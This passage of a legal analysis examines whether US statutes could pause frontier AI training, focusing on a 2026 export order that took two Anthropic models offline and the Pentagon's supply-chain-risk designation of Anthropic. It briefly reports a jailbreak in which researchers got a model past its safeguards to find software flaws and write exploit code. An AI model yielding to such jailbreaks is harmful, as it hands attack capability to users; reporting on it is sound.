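Section 708 lets competing companies, with the president's approval, make agreements that help national defense, and gives them a defense against antitrust suits. Trump used it for munitions makers in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. The Institute for Law & AI suggests that developers could use such an agreement to pause increases in the size of their training runs, or to agree on a pace for them. The antitrust defense matters because competitors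 who agree to limit production would normally risk a suit. An agreement to stop large runs altogether would go further than the institute's suggestion, but section 708 is still the DPA's clearest route to a pause. However, it depends on consent. If one large developer refused to join, it could keep training larger models, which would give the others a strong reason to leave.

### Allocating computing power away from training

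The best argument for a compulsory halt under the DPA relies on the president's power under Title I to allocate "materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense. Chips are materials, and data centers are facilities. Congress has expanded the definition of national defense to include protecting critical infrastructure such as power grids. A federal committee that coordinates use of the act has said these powers can help protect against cyberattacks, terrorism and pandemics, all of which appear in arguments for restricting frontier AI.

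The Commerce Department's rules also support the argument, because they provide for a type of allocation order, called a directive, that can require a company to stop producing an item or prohibit the use of selected facilities. The president could therefore try to issue a directive barring the use of scarce chips for runs above 10^27 operations. The Institute for Law & AI considers a variant in which officials would allocate chips only to companies that met published safety requirements, which would amount to a limited license.

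The government has used allocation orders to stop activities before. In 1942, the War Production Board closed the gold mines under a wartime law with similar wording. The Institute for Law & AI states that the government has not used the allocation power since the end of the Cold War, but the Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in April 2020 to keep N95 masks and other protective equipment in the country. Companies could not export them without the agency's approval.

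Both precedents also show a flaw in the argument, because each order directed a scarce resource to a use that the government considered more urgent. The gold mine order was supposed to send miners and machinery to the copper mines, and the 2020 order kept masks for American hospitals. A pause on training would aim to prevent the work itself, even if the chips then ran video games or sat idle, so it is hard to describe as allocating chips to national defense.

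Suppose the Defense Department needs computing power to find and repair weaknesses in the software that runs power grids, and no supplier has enough to spare. The department orders a developer to give up 20,000 of the 100,000 chips in its cluster. The developer continues its training run of 10^27 operations on the other 80,000 and finishes in about a year instead of nine and a half months. A court would probably uphold that order. To stop the run completely, the government would have to take the remaining 80,000 chips without needing them, or forbid their use for training while allowing other uses.

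A second obstacle is that Title I requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. He must find that the material is scarce, critical and essential to national defense, and that he cannot otherwise meet defense needs without causing appreciable hardship in that market. The Congressional Research Service describes these findings as conditions for any use of Title I, but the statute requires them only for controlling general distribution. An order barring every developer from using chips for large training runs would probably count as such control. The president could plausibly find that advanced chips are scarce. He would have more trouble finding that defense programs lacked chips because developers were using them for training, unless the Defense Department had tried to buy computing power and failed.

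Critics of Biden's AI order argued that the DPA concerns production and does not authorize restrictions. The Institute for Law & AI calls that argument legally dubious. It is right about reporting requirements, since the act expressly allows the government to demand information, but the critics' argument is much stronger against a halt. Every power in Title I serves to get something made or delivered, and even the power to stop one kind of production exists to make room for another. Under the major questions doctrine, a court would also require clearer authorization than the word "allocate" before letting a president shut down the most valuable part of a major industry.

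Congress may soon narrow these powers. The DPA Modernization Act, which a House committee approved 41–0 in April 2026, would let the president use Title I only during a national emergency he had declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. The bill would also limit control of a material's civilian distribution to one year, with one extension of up to 180 days. Even if a court accepted the allocation argument, a pause could then last about 18 months at most.

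### The reporting duty of 2023 and the threat of 2026

The government has tried to apply the DPA to frontier AI twice, and neither attempt involved stopping a training run.

Biden's Executive Order 14110 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies that were developing, or intended to develop, powerful general-purpose models. The companies had to describe their training runs, who held the model weights, how they protected those weights from theft, and how the models performed when testers tried to make them misbehave. The order did not name the section of the DPA it relied on, but the Institute for Law & AI identifies it as mainly section 705. The Commerce Department began requiring reports by late January 2024. It proposed a rule for quarterly reports that September but never finalized it, and no court ruled on the reporting requirement before Trump revoked the order.

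The reporting duty in Biden's order had a reasonable basis in the words of section 705, but it was unusual in practice. Earlier surveys described an industry at one moment, while the order required reports indefinitely. The Commerce Department had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that using section 705 to collect industrial data in peacetime would intrude on American business owners. His objection does not bind a court, but a company challenging a permanent reporting duty could cite it as evidence that even a president has doubted the power.

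The second attempt began as a contract dispute. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA to make the company supply its model without those restrictions. Instead of carrying out the threat, the department moved to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which led to the lawsuit *Anthropic v. Department of War*.

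The threat would have raised a hard question about priority contracts. Under the Commerce Department's rules, a supplier may turn down a rated order if the buyer will not accept its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it does not supply. Anthropic could have argued that its limits on surveillance and weapons were regular terms. The government could have answered that it wanted the same model other customers used, and that a supplier should not decide how the military uses what it buys. The government's position would have been weaker if Anthropic had needed to retrain the model to stop it from refusing certain requests, because the retrained model would have been a new product.

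The 2026 threat does not support a pause, because Hegseth wanted more from a developer, and presidents have normally used the DPA to get more from companies. A president who had called a company's model essential to national defense would also find it awkward to argue later in court that national defense required the company to stop developing models.

### When the Defense Production Act expires

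Most of the act's powers are temporary. They lapsed in October 2025, and Congress revived them in November and then extended them to September 30, 2026. The bill printed in the Congressional Record (2026) extended them again, to December 11, 2026. Trump signed it on September 2, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026). Federal funding also runs out on December 11, and Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) expected Congress to choose between another short extension and a broader package of laws.

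If Congress misses the deadline to renew the act, the president will lose the power to rate contracts, allocate materials and demand information under section 705. The authority to make voluntary agreements is among the few provisions with no expiration date, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2025), so a pause by agreement would remain possible. A pause ordered under Title I would last only as long as Congress kept renewing the act, so lawmakers who opposed the pause could end it by letting the act lapse.

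### Emergency powers over foreign transactions

Unlike the DPA, IEEPA, the 1977 law on foreign economic emergencies, expressly allows the president to "prevent or prohibit" a wide range of transactions after declaring a national emergency. But the emergency must arise from an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes at least substantially from abroad, and a foreign country or foreign national must have an interest in the property involved.

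The president would struggle to meet these conditions if an American company trained a model in Virginia on its own chips. He could establish a foreign threat by declaring that foreign spies were trying to steal the weights. He would still need a foreign interest in the property, and could point to overseas investors who own shares in the developer. But if a few shares were enough, he could close almost any large American company during an emergency. The government would have a much better case if a foreign state fund owned the data center or had bought the right to the finished model. IEEPA might therefore support an order against one foreign-financed training run, but not a general pause.

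IEEPA also has an exemption that matters for AI. In 1988 Congress barred presidents from using the act to regulate, directly or indirectly, the import or export of informational materials such as books and films, and in 1994 it extended the exemption to electronic media. In 2020 a federal judge in Washington, D.C., blocked Trump's first restrictions on TikTok partly because the videos people shared on the app were informational materials. Rinehart cites the exemption as one reason it would be hard to shut down computer programs and communication services under emergency law.

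The exemption would not directly protect a training run, because nothing crosses a border during training. It would matter once the developer publishes weights or answers questions from abroad. The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers a model and its outputs arguably informational materials, and notes that the company Legion Legaltech argued this in a June 2026 suit over the export order against Anthropic's models. The Treasury Department, which administers sanctions under IEEPA, limits the exemption to material that already exists when the transaction occurs. Published weights meet that condition, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until the user asks for it. The government could also reply that weights operate a machine rather than inform anyone, which revives the dispute about functional code.

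In *Learning Resources v. Trump*, decided in February 2026, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) does not authorize tariffs. Trump had relied on the act's power to "regulate" importation when he imposed tariffs in 2025 on imports from nearly every country. Chief Justice Roberts reasoned that a tariff is a tax, that Congress grants the power to set tariffs explicitly when it means to, and that no earlier president had found such a power in IEEPA. Only two justices joined the part of his opinion that relied on the major questions doctrine. Justice Kagan and two others reached the same result through an ordinary reading of the statute.

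The decision does not rule out an AI pause under IEEPA, because a pause is a prohibition and the act expressly allows prohibitions. It matters because six justices read an emergency statute skeptically even in a case about foreign trade, where courts often defer to presidents. A president would be making a claim similar to the one in that case by arguing that a few foreign shareholders bring an entire American industry within IEEPA, or that the word "allocate" in the DPA includes a power to halt AI development. Both readings would be new, and both would rely on a few general words to give the president control over a large part of the economy.

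Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934, a much older statute, lets the president shut radio stations during a war or other proclaimed national emergency. If he proclaims a war or a threat of war, he may also shut facilities for wire communication. The Institute for Law & AI ranks the radio provision among the less promising authorities for overseeing AI. The wire provision would be more useful, because customers reach most frontier models over the internet and the president could try to cut a data center's connections. That would stop a company from serving its customers, but a training run can continue without any outside connection.

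## The June 2026 export order that took two Anthropic models offline

Export control law gave the Trump administration a faster way to cut off a model's customers than closing communication lines. On June 12, 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter about its two newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Within hours, the company disabled both models for all customers worldwide.

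### From the letter to the withdrawal

Anthropic had released the models on June 9. They share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Anthropic offered Mythos 5 only to selected partners who defend computer systems. It offered Fable 5 to the public with stronger safeguards, including classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests for help with hacking.

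According to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), which carried Bloomberg's report on the letter, Anthropic needed a license to export either model to any country or give it to any "foreign person" anywhere, including the company's own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, set no end date for the restrictions and did not explain why they were necessary.

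The letter did not forbid Anthropic to serve Americans, but it took effect immediately, and the company said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the rule also covered foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic therefore switched off both models for everyone.

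Lutnick relaxed the order on June 26. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes a second letter that let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 without a license to a list of approved organizations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Fable 5 stayed under the original order, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time".

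On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, citing the department's evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented", according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. The public could use Fable 5 again the next day. Lutnick wrote that he had acted after Anthropic agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and address them, DW reported. Anthropic also promised to give government evaluators more access to its most capable future models before release. That kind of access was supposed to be voluntary under Executive Order 14409, which was signed ten days before the first letter.

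### What the government feared and how Anthropic replied

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had prompted the model to identify several software vulnerabilities, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. An official told Axios (*Scoop*, 2026) that the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. The official wanted the model locked down until the government had strengthened its own defenses, perhaps within weeks.

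According to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model.

Anthropic replied on the night of the order that officials had given it only verbal evidence of a narrow technique. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that recalling models over such findings would stop nearly all new releases. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration. It still trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases.

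The company ran these tests itself and had a large financial interest in the result. If the results are right, the order did little for security, because an attacker could have used another model. The government's better argument is that the next jailbreak might unlock more dangerous abilities. Anthropic describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards keep Fable 5's users from using the same abilities. The Amazon report showed that those safeguards could fail, but not that they could fail badly enough to expose the most dangerous abilities.

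Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said the department had evaluated the risks itself and that a phone call was not the reason it acted (S&P Global, 2026). He would not confirm that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House.

### The two legal grounds

Kessler's bureau administers the Export Administration Regulations, the rules issued under ECRA, the 2018 export control statute. Companies usually learn from published lists which exports need a license. The bureau can also use an is-informed letter to tell a single company that it needs a license for a particular export. The requirement takes effect immediately, and the public may never see the letter.

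The bureau has sent such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese buyers and often followed them with public rules, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*. The letter to Anthropic was much broader because it covered foreign persons everywhere.

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One was 50 U.S.C. 4817(b)(1), which requires the Commerce Department to control exports of emerging and foundational technologies. The department can impose interim controls by "informing a person that a license is required", so it can use a letter. But the text on govinfo limits this power to technology that the government has already identified under subsection (a).

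That subsection requires the president to run a regular process with the secretaries of commerce, defense, energy and state, including a public comment period (U.S. Code, *Requirements to identify and control the export of emerging and foundational technologies*). In a letter on June 18, four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had complied with the statute's interagency and notice requirements and what evidence supported the order (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026).

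Kessler told the House committee in July that the letter had not gone through interagency review and did not need to, because is-informed letters follow a different procedure from license applications. That may be right about how the bureau issues letters, but it doesn't show that anyone had first identified the technology. Unless an earlier identification covered models like these, the first ground is weak.

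The second ground was 15 C.F.R. 744.22(b), which lets the bureau require a license when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach a "military-intelligence end use" or user in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Lawyers at Mayer Brown, writing on Mondaq, think public reports of the models' hacking abilities give some factual basis for finding such a risk, but they know of no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreign person worldwide.

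The government could answer that a Chinese intelligence officer would not open an account in his own name and might work through a company in Canada. The regulation covers diversion, and this argument supports a wide restriction while officials investigate. The argument is weaker for Anthropic's foreign engineers, since the company knows who they are. Lutnick exempted them two weeks later, at least for Mythos 5.

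### Deemed exports and Anthropic's employees

The rule covered people inside the United States because of the deemed-export doctrine. Under the regulations, releasing technology or source code to a foreign person in the United States counts as an export to the country where that person most recently held citizenship or permanent residency. A company that shows controlled technology to an engineer from India working in San Francisco on a temporary visa has legally exported it to India. The rule does not apply if the engineer has a green card, because permanent residents are not foreign persons.

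*Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born, and concludes that a ban like the order's locks most of the engineers out of their own models. That overstates the effect, because the foreign-born include citizens and permanent residents.

The order's legal basis was strongest for employees who could access the weights. Rozenshtein considers weights the clearest fit for export controls because they are the technology itself. The Biden administration added weights to the control list in January 2025 through its AI Diffusion Rule, and the Trump administration announced that May that it would rescind the rule. The announcement does not settle the matter in Anthropic's favor, because an is-informed letter can cover unlisted items.

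### Whether answering a prompt releases a model

Ordinary customers send text to a server and get text back, without ever receiving the models' weights. The order could lawfully cover these customers only if that exchange is an export.

The bureau took the position in three advisory opinions, issued in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using software on a remote server is not an export if the provider transfers no technology or source code. The services it considered were similar to Fable 5 summarizing a contract for a customer in Toronto. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026, according to the lawyers on Mondaq.

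In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access by foreigners. Its passage suggests that many lawmakers thought the bureau lacked that power. But this is only modest evidence of what the 2018 act means, because only one chamber passed the bill, eight years after the act, and legislators sometimes pass bills to remove doubt about a power an agency may already have.

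If the same customer moves to Boston on a student visa, the government has to rely on the deemed-export rule, which requires a "release". In a 2016 rule, the bureau said that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that potential access to technology is not one, because it does not reveal the technology. According to the Harvard Law Review, it is a considerable stretch to say that a contract summary reveals the model that wrote it.

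The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the machine form of a program. A company may let a foreign employee in the United States use object code, even though a skilled engineer could reconstruct something like the source code from it. Model weights are not object code, but the comparison still helps Anthropic, because the student in Boston receives only the model's answers, which is less than the employee receives.

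The department's best reply is that answering prompts gradually transfers a model's abilities, because a rival can send the model an enormous number of questions and train its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself accused DeepSeek and other foreign laboratories of this practice, known as distillation. The Harvard Law Review responds that access to a model should not count as a release just because distillation is possible, since object code does not count as one just because it can be reverse engineered.

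That response is good but incomplete. A rival can distill a model, copying some of its abilities from its answers alone, without reconstructing the weights. Distillation takes far more questions than an ordinary customer asks, however. The risk would justify limits on bulk use and checks on suspicious accounts, but it gives no reason to stop a Canadian lawyer from summarizing contracts. In June, the government said it was worried about hacking rather than distillation.

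Rozenshtein suggests a theory that does not depend on whether anyone released the model. The regulations define "technology" as information necessary for the development, production or use of a controlled item. If Fable 5 gave a foreign user the missing piece of a controlled hacking tool, that answer could itself be technology, and the user would certainly have received it.

This is the government's most persuasive theory, but only for a small set of answers. Lutnick's letter restricted the models as a whole and did not name the controlled items that their answers would help someone build. Rozenshtein recognizes that a ban on all foreign access would also require proof that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to catch the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed. The Harvard Law Review adds that answers nobody has requested do not yet exist, so restricting them again covers only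 potential access.

Anthropic might also have claimed the exception for software that has already been widely disseminated, an argument the Harvard Law Review considers plausible. But it is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's better argument, that answering prompts does not release the model. If that is right, serving hundreds of millions of users has not disseminated the model either.

### The Legion LegalTech lawsuit

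Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the only known court challenge came from a customer. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that sells lawyers software for drafting documents and managing cases, has some Canadian developers who work in Canada. It sued in federal court in Washington, D.C., on June 23 and asked the judge to set the order aside, according to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026). It also planned to request a preliminary injunction, because the ground it was losing to competitors "cannot be regained after the fact".

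Legion LegalTech claimed a contractual right to use Fable 5, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's authority under both ECRA and IEEPA. Lutnick had cited only ECRA and its regulations, so the IEEPA argument mainly addressed a fallback the government might have tried.

Legion also invoked the major questions doctrine. Rasser (2026) thinks this was Legion's most consequential argument and calls the doctrine central to the February ruling against tariffs in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*. But only three justices relied on it in that case, and Justice Kavanaugh has written that the Court does not apply it to national security. Legion could have answered that turning off a product for American lawyers is a large domestic decision, whatever the order is called.

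No judge ruled on any of this. Legion dropped the suit after Anthropic restored access, its law firm said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. If the suit had continued, the government would have argued that it was moot. In *Altschuld v. Raimondo*, a judge of the same court, the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, dismissed a challenge to federal vaccination requirements as moot because the government had revoked them, and a court cannot give relief from requirements that no longer exist.

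Courts make an exception for disputes that end too quickly for a judge to decide and are likely to arise again for the same plaintiff. The order lasted 18 days, which is short enough to meet the first condition. Legion could have argued that another order was likely by citing Kessler's July remark that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models". Even so, a future plaintiff would be wiser to ask for emergency relief in the first few days than to rely on this exception.

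### What a judge could still review

A future plaintiff would face a harder problem than timing, because in ECRA Congress exempted the department's export control functions from nearly all of the Administrative Procedure Act (50 U.S.C. 4821). That act normally lets someone harmed by a federal agency sue, and a judge can set aside a decision that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. It also requires public notice and comment before most new rules.

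ECRA's exemption removes some of the best arguments against the June order. Without it, ordinary administrative law would have required the department to explain to a judge why it restricted Fable 5 but not other models that could do the same thing, and why it departed from its own cloud-computing opinions.

A court can still hear a claim that officials acted with no legal authority at all, but such claims rarely succeed. In *Changji Esquel Textile Co. v. Raimondo* (2022), a Chinese textile company argued that ECRA did not allow the department to blacklist it over human rights abuses. The D.C. Circuit found the company unlikely to win because an ordinary mistake in reading a statute is not enough. Its decisions bind the court where Legion sued. In *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025), the Supreme Court said that for such a claim to succeed, an agency must have gone entirely beyond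 its powers and violated a specific prohibition in a statute.

Legion's arguments do not fit that standard well. The object-code exclusion is in a regulation, not a statute. The ban on restricting informational materials is a specific statutory prohibition, but it limits IEEPA, which Lutnick did not rely on. The closest fit is section 4817's condition that the government first identify the technology, but Congress wrote it as a limit on a power rather than a prohibition. A court could therefore agree that answering a prompt is not an export and still leave the order in force.

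The exemption does not bar constitutional claims. Courts do not read a statute as barring them unless Congress says so clearly, a rule the Supreme Court applied to a fired CIA employee's case in *Webster v. Doe* (1988). The most useful precedent for a developer is *Ralls Corp. v. Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States* (2014). President Obama had ordered a Chinese-owned company to sell wind farm projects near a Navy site in Oregon, under a law that barred judicial review of his decision. The D.C. Circuit still heard the company's due process claim and held that the government had to show the company the unclassified evidence and let it respond before depriving it of its property.

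Anthropic could have made a similar complaint, since by its account the letter gave no details of the security concern. The government would have replied that the company lost only permission to export, which courts have long refused to treat as a property right, and that in an emergency it can act first and hold the hearing later. Company staff met Commerce officials three days after the letter. The government's argument is fairly strong for an order lasting a few weeks, but it would weaken if an order lasted for months and officials still withheld the unclassified evidence.

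### The free speech objection

The First Amendment also applies despite the exemption. EFF argues that people need access to the best software tools to express themselves, and that export controls are easy to abuse when officials impose them alone and without clear standards. It notes that other models with similar hacking abilities were not controlled.

EFF's strongest point concerns standards. In the 1990s, the government at least published the terms on which it would judge applications under its encryption rules. Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a license but, as far as anyone has reported, not what it would have to show to get one. Without known standards, a developer has at least as much reason to withhold criticism of the government as the encryption vendors had.

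The government would probably answer that it restricted the models because of what they can do to computer networks, regardless of what users discuss with them, so a court should apply intermediate scrutiny at most. It would add that foreigners abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that Anthropic, not the department, cut off Americans' access. Judges also tend to defer to officials on national security.

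That answer works well for the customer in Toronto but is weaker for the student in Boston, because the First Amendment protects foreign nationals who live in the United States. It is also weaker for American readers. The department may not have expected a full shutdown when it sent the letter, but Anthropic announced one the same night, and the restriction on Fable 5 stayed in place until June 30.

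Under intermediate scrutiny, the order's main problem would be its breadth. It blocked poems and tax advice along with hacking, and a better classifier later satisfied the department. But Anthropic built and tested that classifier after the order, so officials could argue that no narrower remedy existed on June 12. A court would probably accept a short emergency restriction on that basis, but not one that continued after the classifier was ready.

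### Why the order could not have stopped training

The June order gave the government control over who could use a finished model, but ECRA does not let the Commerce Department license training itself. The act covers exports, reexports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, which are changes of user or use within a single foreign country. Axios described in-country transfers as domestic transfers, which could be misread as covering transfers between Americans.

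The act also covers certain activities by Americans anywhere in the world, such as supporting foreign military intelligence services or the spread of nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Training a general-purpose model for American customers is not on that list. Officials would have to connect a particular training run to one of the listed activities, and the possibility of later misuse would be a weak connection.

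Suppose a developer uses 10^27 operations to train a model on its own chips in Virginia, employs only engineers who are citizens or permanent residents, and keeps the weights in the building. Nothing leaves the country and no foreign person receives anything, so there is no export to license. If a third of the engineers held temporary visas, an is-informed letter could bar them from the weights and slow the work, but their colleagues could finish the training run. The department could also require a license before the developer copied the weights to a data center abroad.

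The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block models with hacking abilities could also forbid companies from fully automating AI development. A future administration would need a different statute to forbid such work inside the United States.

Even the government's power over access may shrink. The order shut the models down worldwide only because Anthropic could not tell foreign users from American ones. Kessler's warning gives every large developer a reason to build a reliable check of citizenship and residency. A developer with such a check could respond to the next letter by cutting off foreign users and keeping the model available to Americans, though at great cost to its business.

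## Anthropic v. Department of War: limits on singling out one developer

Anthropic did not sue over the June export order, but it was already in court over an earlier action. In February and March 2026, the government had labeled the company a risk to national security and told federal agencies and military contractors to stop dealing with it. Two courts have since ruled on that action under different statutes, and each side has won once.

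### From a contract dispute to a blacklist

The Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, began using Anthropic's Claude models in 2024. The terms of use always ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or block a forbidden use. At first, none of this worried officials, who gave the company a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and signed an agreement with it in July 2025 worth up to $200 million.

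That fall the department asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two, saying Claude was not safe for such work, and offered to help the department move to another supplier. At a meeting on February 24, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth raised the Defense Production Act and gave the company three days to agree or be declared a supply-chain risk. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused in a public statement on February 26.

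In a social media post on February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was directing his department to designate the company a supply-chain risk, and that no military contractor could do any business with it. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had been negotiating with Anthropic, then wrote a four-page risk memo dated March 2, and Hegseth signed the designation the next day. On March 4, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal.

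Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sets out this history in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She had provisionally blocked the government's actions in March. On August 27 she ruled for Anthropic on nearly every claim without a trial, because the important facts were undisputed. Her ruling leaves the department free to stop buying Claude.

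### Retaliation for speech

The First Amendment bars officials from punishing someone for protected speech, even through otherwise lawful actions. Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's actions would discourage an ordinary person from continuing to speak, and that the speech was a substantial motive for those actions.

The government argued that a contract negotiation involves no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Anthropic had argued in public about how the military should use AI, a matter of public concern. The government did not dispute the second element. She relied mainly on officials' written statements as evidence of motive. Hegseth accused the company of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Michael's memo said the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press.

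The burden then shifted to the government to prove that it would have done the same if Anthropic had refused the terms without speaking out, not merely that it could have. Lin found no such proof. Anthropic had imposed the same two limits for two years, and nobody in the government had raised a supply-chain concern until the dispute became public.

The timeline helps the government more than Lin acknowledged. Hegseth made his threat two days before Amodei's statement and tied it to the contract terms. Lin could answer that newspapers had been covering the dispute since January. But the breadth of the measures is better evidence of punishment than their timing. Concern about Claude in weapons systems does not explain why a contractor could not use it for payroll, or why the federal housing finance agency had to stop using it.

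The government also asked for the more lenient *Pickering* test, which courts apply when officials manage their own employees and contractors. The test, named after a 1968 case about a schoolteacher, weighs the speaker's interest against the government's interest in running its operations. Lin held that it did not apply because officials had gone far beyond ending a contract and had tried to make an example of the company. She added that the government would lose under that test too.

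### The missing hearing

A due process claim requires that the government has taken something from the claimant. Damage to reputation is not enough unless it is combined with the loss of a legal right. Lin found that the designation damaged Anthropic's reputation by marking it as a potential saboteur, and that the company lost its right to compete for federal work. She therefore did not need to decide whether Anthropic also had a property interest in its existing contracts.

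Lin used the test from *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976) to decide what procedure the government owed. Under that test, a court weighs the private interest at stake and the government's interest, including the burden of providing additional safeguards. It also considers the risk of error under the existing procedure and how much those safeguards would help. In *Mathews*, the Supreme Court let the government stop a man's disability benefits without a full hearing first, partly because he could respond in writing.

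The risk of error was the deciding factor. Anthropic cannot access a model once the department has installed it, and the department tests each new version before using it, yet Michael's memo warned that the company might disable Claude or change its behavior during a military operation. Anthropic could have explained these facts in a letter, but it learned what the memo said only through the lawsuit. Michael repeated the claim in a court declaration on March 17 but left it out of his next one, a week later. The government has since argued instead that Anthropic might tamper with a future model.

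Lin accepted that a real emergency can justify acting first and holding the hearing later. The government showed no emergency, and the department itself decides when to install a new model. She held that in such a case officials must give the company notice, show it the unclassified evidence and let it answer at least in writing.

### The statutory failings and the claim Anthropic lost

Hegseth made the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252, which addresses the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a national security system. Lin read this as covering hidden acts, not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Hegseth also had to consider less intrusive measures and explain to Congress why they would not work. He stated that none were available, but the record contains no discussion of any. The department's rules call for the under secretary for intelligence to write a risk assessment.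 Michael, who held a different post and was negotiating against the company, wrote it instead.

Lin also found the designation arbitrary, because the government's reasons had shifted and looked like a pretext. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on contractors' other business with Anthropic. Lin also ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and State Departments, that had carried out Trump's order.

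Anthropic lost its separation-of-powers claim. It argued, citing the steel seizure case, that Trump had no authority to order every agency to stop using its products. Lin replied that alleging the president exceeded a statute does not by itself raise a constitutional claim, and that Anthropic had not shown Trump lacked constitutional authority of his own. The ruling gives little support to a pause by executive order, which would restrict what private companies do with their own computers rather than what software agencies use.

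### The D.C. Circuit's contrary result

Hegseth had also designated Anthropic under a second statute, 41 U.S.C. 4713, and challenges under that law go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. On April 8 the court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges gave less weight to one company's financial losses than to the danger of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an armed conflict.

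On September 25 the court ruled for the government 2–1. The main difference from the California case lies in the wording of the statutes.

| | Section 3252 | Section 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who poses the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What the person might do | Sabotage, malicious functions or other subversion | The same kinds of sabotage, taking data, or otherwise manipulating the product |
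| Result | Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld it |

Judge Katsas held that Anthropic "manipulates" Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks, and that the word does not require a bad motive, according to the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the other law, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Judge Henderson dissented, writing that "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026).

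Henderson has the better argument about the wording. Every developer trains its models to refuse some requests, so under the majority's reading every frontier model is a manipulated product, and the secretary may choose which supplier to exclude. That reading does have a practical basis, since an unexpected refusal in combat could be as harmful as sabotage.

The majority also rejected Anthropic's free speech and due process claims. The two rulings are harder to reconcile on those claims, although the courts reviewed different actions. Lin considered the social media posts, the government-wide ban and the contractor boycott together, while the D.C. Circuit reviewed a designation that covers only Defense Department work. Hegseth had also formally found an urgent national security interest for that designation.

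Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on October 13, and the request was still pending in mid-November. Lin's ruling remained in effect after the September decision. The government had appealed her provisional March order, but both sides asked the Ninth Circuit to wait for the D.C. Circuit. For now, the department may remove Claude from its systems and stop contractors from using it on department work, but the rest of the government may keep using it.

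### The case for deference

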